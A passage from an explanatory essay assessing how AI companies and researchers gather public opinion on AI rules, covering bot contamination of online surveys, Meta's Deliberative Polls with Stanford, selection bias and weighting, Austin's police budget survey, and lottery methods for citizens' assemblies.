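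Prolific also paid for the main evidence on how common the problem is. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the company's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey firms. On a thirteenth platform, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, it flagged about 16% of 400 responses. In a trial, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people.

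That is a strong result for a small trial, but a detector that wrongly flags 2% of people could easily make no mistakes in 124 attempts. The responses it flagged, fewer than 1% of the total, could therefore all be false alarms. Andrew Gordon of Prolific, the study's lead author, suspects instead that they came from old-fashioned bots, because the flagged answers were poor and the chatbots he tested outperformed humans on nearly every measure. The trial also provides little evidence of how well the detector would catch a program designed to evade it. Westwood points out that outside researchers cannot test this because Prolific has not given them access to the detector.

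Contamination at these levels is a modest problem for a worldwide total. If 1% of a sample is fake and every fake answer supports the same rule, support on an evenly divided question rises from 50% to 50.5%. If 16% is fake, support rises to 58%. Fake answers can distort results for single countries much more easily. The seventh round of Global Dialogues had about 16 people per country. If two of those 16 were fake and supported the same rule, while the rest were evenly split, support would be 56%.

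Human fraud could do the same damage. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes people who trade Mechanical Turk account numbers and answer surveys from a different country than they claim. A false location is as harmful as a false opinion when a sample relies on a dozen or so people to represent a nation.

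Real participants may also ask a chatbot to write their answers, which Rothschild and colleagues treat as a separate problem from automated respondents. This matters most when organisers ask for principles in people's own words, as PRISM did, though Kirk and colleagues discouraged participants from using AI to write them. If participants use it anyway, a company asking the public how its model should behave may get back the opinions its model already produces.

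## Deliberative Polls on AI: Meta's forums and what happens inside small groups

Most of the surveys described so far record people's first reactions to questions they may never have considered. A Deliberative Poll surveys the same people twice, before and after they read briefings, talk in small groups and question experts. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the late 1980s. He directs the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has run more than 150 of these polls and has worked with Meta since 2023 to ask the public about AI.

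### How a Deliberative Poll works

Meta's first forum on AI took place online over a weekend in October 2023 and followed Fishkin's usual sequence:

1. A polling company asks a sample of the population about a list of proposals. In 2023, people rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).
2. The organisers send participants a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, after an advisory committee has checked it for balance. Meta's briefing was about 50 pages long.
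3. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, in this case of 8 to 12 people, and each group drafts questions for the experts.
4. Experts with competing views answer those questions in a session that everyone attends.
5. Participants answer the survey again, individually. The groups do not have to agree on anything.
6. A control group answers both surveys but takes no part in the event. Its answers show how far opinions moved for other reasons.

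Democracy Technologies, an online magazine that observed the forum, reports that participants attended two sessions of about three hours each.

Fishkin argues that most people have little time to study public questions, so an ordinary poll collects quick reactions. Open meetings hear only from whoever turns up. In his view, a random sample given time, information and people to argue with should show what the whole public would think under the same conditions. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) defends the resulting changes of mind on similar grounds. It argues that people who disagree about the right answer can still accept the procedure as fair. Participants also hear facts and objections they would otherwise have missed, and if they change their minds, they mostly do so for reasons they endorse.

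This case depends on participants resembling the public before they deliberate, and on the weekend's deliberation informing their opinions without steering them. If participants don't resemble the public, the poll measures what an unusual group thinks after reflection.

### From 16,344 interviews to 1,545 participants

Meta chose Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for the 2023 forum. Fishkin's method calls for a random sample, but YouGov recruited from its opt-in panels. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports how many people remained at each step.

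| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interviewed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Interested in taking part | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Invited to deliberate | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Took part | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Assigned to control group | 472 | 291 | 350 | 389 | 1,502 |
| Finished as controls | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 | 1,108 |

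About 9% of the people YouGov interviewed ended up deliberating. Two thirds dropped out at the first step by not expressing interest in joining online discussions. Of those invited, 39% took part and completed the final survey, while 74% of the control group completed it. The difference is unsurprising, since controls only had to fill in another survey while participants gave up much of a weekend.

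Chang and colleagues nevertheless call the participants "highly representative" of the four populations and say that the results apply to the general public. The lab's announcement, *Navigating the Future of AI*, describes them as "scientific samples". Part of the evidence is that participants and controls were similar in age and gender, and that YouGov weighted both groups to match each country's population on age, gender and education, plus race in the United States.

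Chang and colleagues also checked whether participants held the same opinions as the target population before the process began (attitudinal representativeness). They compared the participants' first answers with those of the controls. But the controls had also said they were interested in deliberating, so both groups could differ from the rest of the public in the same way and still match each other. Comparing participants with the 10,868 people who had not expressed interest would have been a much better test. The data for that test probably exist, since YouGov's first interview appears to have doubled as the survey taken before deliberation, but Chang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

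The German sample did badly even on the easier test. With 36 proposals and the usual 5% significance threshold, chance alone should produce about two differences per country. There were three in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States, but 13 in Germany. German participants were more cautious than the controls. They were less willing to let chatbots use people's online activity or pass as human without telling the user, and more strongly favoured scientific and internationally recognised sources. The most likely explanation is that people with these views were more willing to give up the weekend to take part.

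Chang and colleagues defend the sample by pointing out that the differences were small and that both German groups were on the same side of the midpoint. That is a good answer for a company that only wants to know whether Germans support or oppose a proposal, but it is less helpful for measuring the effects of deliberation, because those were small too. When asked whether informed users should be free to use chatbots in any way they like, including for romantic relationships, German participants started at 3.8 and controls at 4.8. After the weekend, participants had risen to 4.3, still below the controls, who had not deliberated. On this question, the starting gap between the groups was about twice as large as the change in participants' views.

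### Chatbot users and everyone else

The American sample probably also overrepresented chatbot users, a trait that YouGov did not weight for. Before deliberating, 59.5% of American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. The Pew Research Center, which recruits its American panel by randomly sampling home addresses, found in July 2023 that about 18% of adults had ever used ChatGPT. YouGov's question covered more products and came three months later, but those differences are unlikely to explain a threefold gap.

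Chang and colleagues conclude that users and non-users "generally had similar views", which fits Brazil and Germany better than the United States. American users were about 20 percentage points more in favour of humanlike chatbots than non-users. They were also 20 to 30 points more in favour of letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romance, and of using chatbots to help with human relationships. In Spain, the widest gap was about 15 points, on humanlike chatbots.

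These gaps allow a rough estimate of the bias. If users are 60% of a sample but 20% of the population, and their support for a proposal is 25 points higher than non-users', the sample overstates public support by 0.4 × 25, or 10 points. About 37% of American participants supported unrestricted use at the start, so public support could have been closer to 27%. Weighting on other traits would probably remove only part of this bias.

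Neblo and colleagues (2010), in *Who Wants to Deliberate—And Why?*, asked Americans whether they would be willing to deliberate, and also invited people to a real discussion with their member of Congress. Willingness was more common than sceptics had expected, and it was highest among people less likely to take part in ordinary party politics. This offers some reassurance about volunteers in general, since an invitation to deliberate may attract people who avoid campaigns and political meetings. But the finding concerns politics, and people tired of party politics are not necessarily curious about chatbots. Meta's forum seems to have attracted people who already used the technology.

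### What changed over the weekend

Opinions can shift between two surveys because of the news, or because answering the first survey made people think. Chang and colleagues used the control group to allow for this, with a calculation called difference in differences:

net change = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

The table shows some of the largest net changes, in points on the scale from 0 to 10.

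| Proposal | Country | Participants | Controls | Net change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use past conversations without informing the user | Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Use past conversations without informing the user | United States | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |
| Use past conversations if users know and can delete them | Spain | +0.83 | −0.16 | +0.99 |
| Take information mainly from the user's national organisations | Germany | +0.48 | −0.53 | +1.01 |
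| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible if users know | Spain | +0.90 | +0.20 | +0.70 |

Without the controls, the American shift on past conversations would look more than 50% larger than it was. The same calculation for 36 proposals in four countries gives 144 net changes, of which 30 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about seven. Spain had eleven of the significant changes and the United States had four.

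Opinions changed most consistently on the use of past conversations. In Brazil, Spain and the United States, deliberation reduced support for using past conversations without informing users, and increased support for using them if users knew and could delete their history. Final support for the second proposal was between 78% and 88% in every country. Support that high would remain a majority even if the sample were considerably biased, and a company could reasonably rely on it.

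Difference in differences assumes that participants' and controls' opinions would have changed by the same amount if nobody had deliberated. This assumption is less plausible for Germany, where the two groups started with different opinions. Slightly more than half of the net German change on national organisations came from controls, who had not deliberated, becoming less favourable.

Changes in percentages can also mislead because they don't show whose views changed. In Germany, agreement that chatbots meant for information should be consistent and predictable rose by 12 points, while "don't know" fell by 11. The event seems mainly to have helped undecided people form a view, which is worthwhile but different from changing the minds of people who disagreed.

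Participants learned a modest amount. In every country, they improved most on the question of what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, that is, to make things up. Afterwards, 60% of the Germans, half of the Americans and a third of the Brazilians answered it correctly. Fishkin's claim to measure informed opinion therefore holds only to a degree.

Users and non-users generally moved closer together, as Fishkin would hope, but in Brazil and Spain their disagreement over letting chatbots give offensive answers grew.

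### The forums since 2023

The Stanford lab has since run several more Deliberative Polls on AI, most of them with Meta.

| Date | Subject | Countries | Participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | AI agents | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 |
| October 2025 | Regulation of automated decisions | United States | 202, plus 52 from Colorado |
| November 2025 | AI agents, industry-wide | India, United States | 503 |
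| November 2025 | AI glasses | India, United States | 550 |

In the 2024 forum, participants wanted AI agents to remember a user's preferences only if the user opted in. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab recruited each country's sample separately and had 1,033 controls (*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2025). CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, reports that participants and controls were balanced on demographic traits and attitudes to AI, and that large majorities had already used AI (*Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*). Many adults in India and Nigeria did not use the internet at all in 2024, so these majorities suggest that participants were considerably more connected than their compatriots. Meta offers participants devices, internet access and childcare where needed, but this helps only people whom the recruiters have already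 reached.

It is also unclear whom the 2024 participants were supposed to represent. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* describes the forum as gathering feedback from Meta's users, then treats the results as the view of "the public in these regions". A sample could represent one of these populations very well and the other poorly.

Stanford itself organised the October 2025 poll, which concerned a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions in areas such as hiring and housing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 273 people in the national control group and 67 in the Colorado one. Even if the samples were random, the margin of error on an evenly divided question would be about 7 percentage points for the 202 national participants and 14 for the 52 Coloradans.

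The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants in the Industry-Wide Forum, a joint event of Meta and five other companies, favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial tasks. They became more open to riskier uses if the agent had to ask for approval before finalising an action. Global Dialogues found a similar demand for permission in high-stakes settings. Its participants also came from an opt-in panel but did not spend a weekend deliberating, which suggests that this preference does not depend on the format. The lab's associate director, Alice Siu, has said that more companies would join a second forum in 2026.

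In June 2026 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab published its findings on AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees. Its American report covers 319 participants. Opposition to glasses that automatically determine when to record rose from 55% to 73%. Support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 63% to 80%, and support for having no rules in public places fell from 36% to 24%.

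The American report contains less evidence about selection than the 2023 one. It describes the participants as representative but does not give the number of people invited or the size of the control group. At the start, participants and controls differed on only two proposals, both about letting the glasses' AI assistant decide how people may use the glasses, and participants opposed both more. The report does not subtract the controls' changes from the participants', so some of the shifts might have happened without deliberation. In 2023, American controls shifted more than a third as much as participants did on past conversations.

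### Do small groups push people to extremes?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion often makes like-minded people more extreme, a tendency known as group polarisation. Sunstein (2009) describes an experiment in which small groups of French citizens discussed their president and American foreign aid. They already liked the president and distrusted the United States, and both attitudes were stronger after the discussion.

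Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie found the same tendency in Colorado in 2005. They recruited about 60 people from Boulder, a liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one, and screened out those whose politics did not fit their city's reputation. Groups of about six, each from a single city, discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, which widened the gap between the cities. Opinion within each city also became less varied, as members of each group came to agree more with one another.

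According to Sunstein, like-minded groups polarise because their members mostly hear arguments for one side, grow more confident when others agree with them, and want the group's approval. A Deliberative Poll weakens all of these pressures. Organisers assign people to groups at random, so most groups contain some disagreement. The briefing supplies arguments that the group might not have raised, and participants give their final answers in private.

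Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, checked whether this works, using 21 Deliberative Polls and 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. They looked for three distortions:

- *Homogenisation*: opinions within a group become less varied.
- *Polarisation*: the group's average moves towards the nearer end of the scale. A group that starts at 6.5 out of 10 would move to 7, for example.
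- *Domination*: the average moves towards the starting position of socially advantaged members. Suppose four graduates in a group of ten begin at 8 and the other six people at 5. The group's average is 6.2, and domination would pull it towards 8.

None of the three occurred routinely or strongly. Opinions within groups became very slightly more alike, while the group averages tended, if anything, to move towards the middle of the scale and away from the views of advantaged members. A single group can move in any direction by chance, but the paper covers a large number of groups, so this is good evidence that discussion does not inevitably polarise people. Fishkin co-wrote the paper and has an obvious interest in the result, but persuasion did not follow Sunstein's pattern at American town-hall meetings with random seating either.

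The Colorado and Deliberative Poll results are compatible because the groups differed in composition and structure. The lesson for an AI company is to avoid sorting participants into like-minded groups. For instance, a forum that recruited through a fan community for AI companions would produce groups much like those in Colorado.

Group averages can also hide changes. If half of a group moves up two points and the other half moves down two, the average stays the same. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change to people selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments, and warns that standard measures of polarisation may miss the complicated ways opinions reorganise.

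### Who talks, and who is in the room

Critics of deliberation worry that educated and confident people will dominate, because they usually speak more and may be more persuasive. Siu, in an essay on inequality in deliberation, argues that a well-structured discussion prevents advantages in skill and status from becoming advantages in influence. The Stanford platform tries to provide that structure without a human moderator. Speakers queue for 45-second turns, and the software prompts quiet members to contribute.

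The observer from Democracy Technologies saw mixed results. Many people didn't realise they could end their turn early, so groups sat in silence until the time ran out. Some participants kept their cameras off and said nothing despite repeated prompts. In the 2025 forum on AI glasses, more than 90% of the American participants agreed that the platform gave everyone an opportunity to take part, but this doesn't show that everyone did. Luskin and colleagues' findings may not carry over fully to groups run by software.

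The final survey limits the power of a vocal minority because it gives someone who never spoke the same weight as someone who used every turn. Talkative participants can still influence the result by persuading others, but they cannot add votes the way supporters in the medicine-dose example could by writing more statements.

Random assignment to small groups cannot correct a skewed sample, because the groups are drawn from that sample. If 60% of participants have used a chatbot but only 20% of the public has, a typical group of ten will have six users instead of two. Six users will probably raise more examples of helpful chatbots than two would, and the non-users will hear fewer people share their doubts. Weighting can later reduce the users' share of the answers, but it cannot recreate the conversation a representative group would have had.

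### Briefings, wording and sponsors

Every participant reads the same briefing, so a slant in it could affect all the groups at once. Meta's generative AI and governance teams and Stanford together set the topics for the 2023 forum, which Meta sponsored. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that had worked on earlier forums for Meta, wrote the educational materials. An advisory committee vetted them, and outside groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the materials for the Industry-Wide Forum. Vetting is a sensible safeguard against false or one-sided claims, but reviewers do not necessarily choose which questions a briefing covers. Canning Malkin, a researcher on citizens' assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that government bodies often set limits on a deliberation before anyone has selected the participants or experts.

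Some of the 2023 wording favoured the product. Participants rated proposals that chatbots should use past conversations "to offer the best user experience", and that they should use conversational tactics to draw out people's deepest feelings "to offer the greatest potential support". Both proposals assumed a benefit, and neither mentioned that a company might gain from keeping people talking. The second won 71% support in Brazil. A version about tactics "to increase the time users spend with the chatbot" would presumably have done worse.

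The options in the AI glasses forum had a similar gap. Participants chose among three approaches to recording: the glasses decide alone, the glasses ask the wearer, or the wearer controls everything. None gave bystanders a say, although participants repeatedly raised bystanders' privacy in discussion. The 86% who supported control by the wearer might have preferred a rule requiring other people's consent if it had been offered.

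The share of participants who saw AI as having a positive impact rose in all ten national samples for which the lab has published figures from Meta's forums. The samples date from 2023 to 2025, and the increases ranged from 1 to 12 percentage points. In the United States, the share rose from 49.8% before the event to 54.4% after it in 2023, and from 38.2% to 47.2% in 2025. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) lists as its first key finding that a majority in each country viewed AI positively, though in the United States this was true only after the event.

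Ten increases out of ten are unlikely to be a coincidence. They could come from a favourable briefing or from learning about a technology that many participants had found unfamiliar and somewhat threatening. The 2023 comparison with controls covers the policy proposals but not this question, so it cannot show how much the event contributed. In a separate deliberation with a control group, listed on Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues found that participants who learned about specific uses of AI in decision-making became more supportive of it. This shows that deliberation can increase support, but Fishkin and Siu were among the researchers, and the result may depend on which uses were selected for participants to learn about.

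There is also evidence that Meta's briefing did not dictate the results. Participants in all four countries considered the same proposals in 2023, yet support for humanlike chatbots rose from 38% to 54% in Spain and fell slightly in Germany. Participants also became less supportive of some practices that a technology company might want, such as using personal conversations without informing people. Chang and colleagues do not describe a direct test, which would give randomly chosen groups briefings written by different organisations, such as Meta and a privacy charity, and compare their final answers.

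Sponsors can also frame the results afterwards. Stanford's summary of the 2024 forum emphasises consent, privacy and control, whereas Meta's emphasises that the public "supports a vision for personalized AI". Both fit the findings, since participants liked personalisation as long as they controlled it. In 2023, Meta had not committed to any particular follow-up on the results. It does credit its 2022 forum on harassment in virtual reality with helping to bring about an automatic muting tool, though this is a product feature rather than a rule for an AI model.

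### Comparing discussion groups with chatbots

Hewitt and colleagues indirectly check the briefings by replacing the whole event with a short conversation. They recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific and gave each of them one of 12 topics from four earlier Deliberative Polls. The topics covered 65 proposals, 34 of them from Meta's 2023 forum. Three quarters discussed their topic with one of six language models, and the rest talked to a model about travel. The conversations about the proposals lasted ten minutes on average.

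Proposals that had gained support in the Deliberative Polls also tended to gain support after these conversations, and the association was statistically significant for both the Meta questions and those on American politics. There was no such association among people who had talked about travel, so repeating the survey or using a chatbot does not explain it. This suggests that Meta's briefing and the people who attended were not solely responsible for the direction of change, since a different group who had not read the briefing moved in broadly similar directions.

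But language models are not neutral judges of a briefing about language models. The six models came from companies that sell AI products, including Meta, and may have been trained on the same public arguments that shaped the briefing. The 2023 results had also been public for over a year before the experiment, so some models could have been trained on them too. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a similar direction of change does not mean the two processes work the same way. They also concede that experts must choose what goes into a Deliberative Poll's briefing, and that nobody can make this choice without bias.

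The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the original American polls but was essentially unchanged (+0.03) after the chatbot conversations. The overall spread of opinions grew slightly after the conversations, but not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that users may hear what they want to hear more often from models than from political opponents, but they did not test this explanation.

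A company might replace discussion groups with chatbots because ten minutes with a model costs far less than a weekend with experts. Average opinion might shift in much the same direction, but participants would never have to answer someone who disagrees with them, and the company's own product could shape the opinions that the company then uses to write its rules.

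## Correcting for who volunteers: Austin's budget survey and citizens' assemblies

Organisers who cannot stop people from selecting themselves can still try to correct for it by weighting the answers, as YouGov did for Meta's forums, or by holding a lottery among the volunteers so that the final group resembles the population. A budget survey in Austin, Texas, shows that weighting can still leave a large bias when a news event changes who answers.

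### Austin's police budget

On 1 May 2020, the city of Austin opened an online survey where residents could propose changes to its budget. Gelauff and Goel designed the survey with the city and analyse its results in *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* (2024). Respondents moved money between 11 services, including the police, libraries and public health, in steps of $250,000. They could not cut any service by more than 5%, and the total had to stay the same. To take part, people only had to state that they lived in Austin and pass an automatic check for bots.

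On 25 May, a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, and protests spread across the United States. Until then the website had received fewer than 100 responses a day. In the first week of June it received more than 1,000 a day, and by the end of the month the total had reached 37,006. The city ran a revised survey in 2021 and received 1,525 valid responses.

| | 1–29 May 2020 | 29 May–6 June 2020 | 6–30 June 2020 | 2021 |
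| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wanted to cut the police budget | 43% | 93% | 87% | 46% |
| The same, weighted by age | 49% | 87% | 84% | – |
| Wanted to increase it | 23% | 3% | 6% | 41% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 3% | 30% | 17% | 5% |
| Renters | 36% | 66% | 52% | 32% |

Gelauff and Goel used a kind of median to combine the submitted budgets into one. The responses from before the rush left police funding unchanged, while the later ones cut it by 3%, or $13 million. The city, which was also facing protests, then announced a cut of $11 million. If the survey had closed in May, as planned, its recommendation might have been quite different. An AI company that asked the public about chatbot rules just after a widely reported scandal could have the same problem.

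### Changed minds or different people

The share wanting cuts could have jumped from 43% to 93% because residents changed their minds about the police, or only because more residents who already wanted cuts answered the survey. Among people who gave their age, 642 answered in the first period and 29,545 in the second. If the percentages in the table apply to them, the number who wanted cuts rose from about 275 to 27,600, while the number who didn't want them rose from about 370 to 1,950. In a city of nearly a million people, 27,600 could easily have wanted cuts all along.

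Gelauff and Goel first checked whether the shift came from an influx of young people and renters. Weighting the responses to match the city's age distribution reduced the shift from 51 points to 38, so age explains only about a quarter of it. Weighting by home ownership or race also left a large shift. But these checks cannot detect a change in who responds within a group, such as young renters who wanted cuts becoming much more likely to answer than those who did not.

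The researchers also used software to sort the responses into three clusters of similar budgets. The cluster least willing to cut police funding dominated in May, but afterwards the three were much more evenly balanced. The mix of clusters stayed far steadier in 14 other online votes on public spending, so ordinary fluctuation is unlikely to explain the shift in Austin. Either a change of opinion or a change in turnout would produce this pattern. People's written reasons for taking part also shifted sharply, which suggests that turnout played some role.

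The main evidence that opinions changed comes from 2021, when respondents were mostly older homeowners, as in May 2020. That year 33% wanted a significant cut to the police budget, compared with 12% in May 2020, even though the city had already moved money out of it. In a follow-up survey of 204 people, 40% said their ideal police force had become smaller over the past year or two, and 25% said it had become larger. Gelauff and Goel conclude that opinion really changed and that disagreement about the police widened.

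Some people probably changed their minds, but these figures don't show how much of the jump to 93% came from them. Support for any cut was only three points higher in 2021 than in May 2020, while support for an increase had nearly doubled. Even that comparison is imprecise, because the 2021 survey asked people to choose labels such as "significant decrease" instead of amounts, and they no longer had to balance the budget. Some people who had wanted a cut in 2020 may also have been satisfied with the one they got. The follow-up survey relied on people's memory of their earlier views, and its respondents had volunteered twice. Gelauff and Goel acknowledge the self-selection and the changed baseline, and recommend following the same people over several years, which would be a much better test.

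### Raking and its limit

Gelauff and Goel weighted by one trait at a time. To match several traits at once, survey companies often use raking. Software adjusts the weights until the sample matches the population on one trait, then does the same for the next, which slightly upsets the first match. It repeats this cycle until all the traits match. Raking needs only the population's totals for each trait, so it works even when nobody knows how many people have a particular combination of traits, such as being young and renting.

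In this invented example, 100 people answer a survey about a proposed chatbot rule. In the population, 30% are young and 50% rent their homes.

| Group | Respondents | After matching age | After matching housing | Final weighted number | Support the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young renters | 40 | 24.0 | 23.1 | 23.5 | 80% |
| Young owners | 10 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 60% |
| Older renters | 20 | 28.0 | 26.9 | 26.5 | 50% |
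| Older owners | 30 | 42.0 | 43.8 | 43.5 | 20% |

Half of the respondents are young, but the target is 30%, so the software multiplies the weights of the young groups by 0.6 and those of the older groups by 1.4. Renters now make up 52% of the weighted sample, above their target of 50%, so it slightly lowers the weights of both renter groups and raises those of both owner groups. That reduces the young share to 29.3%, and a few more rounds bring both traits to their targets. Support for the rule falls from 54% before raking to 45% after it, which reverses the majority in this case.

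Raking works well if the people who answer hold the same views as the people like them who don't. Otherwise it fails the same way as the age and gender quotas discussed earlier. If half of every age group distrusts AI companies, and those people respond at half the rate of the other half, distrust in the sample will be 33% in every age group instead of 50%. Any weighted average of the age groups will also be 33%.

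Raking on distrust itself would solve the problem, but the organisers would need a reliable estimate of distrust in the whole population. They would also have to realise beforehand that distrust affects who responds.

### Letters, volunteers and a lottery

Sortition means choosing the members of a body by lottery. It is used to recruit citizens' assemblies, groups of ordinary people who hear evidence and make recommendations on a public question. Organisers first invite thousands of people at random, then hold a lottery among those who volunteer, using quotas to keep the assembly's makeup close to the population's.

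Climate Assembly UK, which six House of Commons committees commissioned, is a good example because its organisers published so much about its recruitment. Parliament sent letters to 30,000 households in November 2019. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) estimates that these reached 60,000 eligible people, of whom about 1,700, or 2.9%, volunteered. A computer then chose 110 volunteers to match the population on age, gender, ethnicity, education, region, urban or rural home, and concern about climate change. In early 2020, 108 of them began discussing how Britain should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050.

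A common worry about citizens' assemblies is that enthusiasts will be overrepresented. Climate Assembly UK addressed this with a quota on climate concern, using an Ipsos MORI poll as the benchmark. According to its report, *The path to net zero*, 18% of members were "not very" or "not at all" concerned about climate change, compared with 14% of the public. The organisers had given sceptics a few extra seats in case some dropped out. One member, Chris from Oxford, had expected a one-sided group and was surprised to meet people in "complete denial".

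The quota worked less well for the most sceptical. People who were not at all concerned about climate change would have had 6.5 of the 110 seats under proportional representation, but only four were among the 1,715 volunteers whose data Flanigan and colleagues analysed, and three attended. If the letters reached this group in proportion, about one in 900 of them volunteered, compared with one in 35 people overall. Someone who is unconcerned about climate change but gives up several weekends to discuss it is probably not typical of people with that view, so even filling all the seats would not have guaranteed that the assembly heard what most of them think.

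### Estimating each person's chance of volunteering

Quotas fix the number of seats for each trait but leave open which volunteers fill them. The 2020 method of Flanigan and colleagues tries to reverse the self-selection person by person. It estimates *q*, the probability that a person volunteers after receiving an invitation, and makes each volunteer's chance of winning a seat proportional to 1 ÷ *q*. Suppose that one volunteer comes from a group in which 8% accept and another from a group in which 1% do. The method makes the second volunteer eight times as likely as the first to get a seat. From invitation to seat, the two steps cancel out:

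chance of a seat after an invitation = *q* × (*c* ÷ *q*) = *c*

Here *c* is nearly the same for everyone, so people from reluctant groups have the same chance of serving as people from eager ones.

Organisers know who volunteered but have no details about the people who ignored the invitation letter. Flanigan and colleagues therefore compared Climate Assembly UK's volunteers with 1,915 respondents to the European Social Survey, a survey of the general population. Their model starts with a baseline 8.8% chance of volunteering and multiplies it by a factor for each of a person's traits, such as having few qualifications. A factor of 0.5 would mean that half of the people who would otherwise volunteer decline because of that trait. Highly educated, older and urban people were the most likely to volunteer. The lowest estimated chance for anyone in the volunteer pool was 0.78%.

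With these estimates, every group's expected number of seats was within one seat of its fair share. In simulations of 60 million people, everyone had almost exactly the same chance of serving. The selection method in common use at the time gave some people less than half an equal chance and others 1.3 times an equal chance. But the simulated people volunteered at exactly the rates the model had estimated, so these results confirm that the lottery works when the estimates are right, but don't test whether they were right for Britain.

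That requires several assumptions to hold. The chance of volunteering must depend only on the measured traits, and each trait must act independently of the others. The comparison survey must represent the population. Everyone must have some chance of saying yes, and the organisers must send enough letters to find volunteers of every kind. The assumption about measured traits is the hardest to believe for an assembly on AI, because two graduates of the same age in the same city would get the same *q* even if one used chatbots all day and the other refused to use them.

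Flanigan and colleagues left climate concern out of their main analysis because so few unconcerned people volunteered. When they put it back, almost none of the pools they simulated from 60,000 invited people contained enough unconcerned volunteers for the method to work. The method worked when they simulated inviting 600,000 people. Measuring the attitude that drives self-selection therefore helps, but it can require inviting ten times as many people.

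### A fairer lottery among volunteers

In 2021 the same researchers and the head of the Sortition Foundation, the non-profit that had recruited Climate Assembly UK, published a method that needs no estimates of who volunteers. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) takes the pool of volunteers and the quotas as given and makes the volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow.

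Quotas usually make it impossible to give every volunteer an equal chance of selection. If four women and two men volunteer for one female and one male seat, each woman has a 25% chance and each man a 50% chance, whatever the algorithm. With seven traits and hundreds of volunteers, many panels can satisfy the quotas, but the older software tended to produce some kinds of panel far more often than others. It added people one at a time, picking anyone who would not break a quota later, and did not control each volunteer's overall chance of selection.

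The new algorithm, LEXIMIN, works in two steps:

1. It builds a set of panels that all satisfy the quotas, and gives each panel a probability. It chooses the panels and probabilities so that the least likely volunteer has the highest possible chance of a seat, then does the same for the next least likely, and so on.
2. It draws one panel at random according to those probabilities.

Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with the older software on ten real pools. The largest had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, the same numbers as Climate Assembly UK, so the average chance of selection was 6.4%. The older software gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6%. The volunteers whom the older software almost never chose tended to have many traits that were overrepresented in the pool, such as a university degree, their age and their region.

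With LEXIMIN, organisers can also hold the lottery in public. For an assembly in Michigan, they numbered 1,000 panels from 000 to 999 and drew three digits from lottery machines. Volunteers could look up how many of the panels included them. The 2020 method would be harder to explain to someone who wasn't chosen, because their chance depends on a statistical model of how willing similar people are to volunteer.

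LEXIMIN assumes only that the quotas are sensible and that the pool contains enough people to fill them. It needs so few assumptions because it equalises chances of selection only among the 2.9% who volunteered. In the one pool where Flanigan and colleagues checked combinations of traits, such as young women, the two algorithms represented these groups about equally well. LEXIMIN is clearly fairer to volunteers, but there is little reason to think that its panels resemble the public more closely.

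### Proposals for citizens' assemblies on AI

*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) had already called for sortition to help govern AI. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist who helps design citizens' assemblies, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister. Both returned to the idea in 2026, when they thought there was much less time.

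In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), Landemore proposed a global constitution for AI, written in three stages. First, chatbots would ask people worldwide what they want from AI and what it should never do, and language models would turn the answers into a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. Landemore would prefer to start with in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, and presents the online consultation as the second-best option because it is fast. The constitution would have no legal force but, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, could gain influence as governments and campaigners invoked it.

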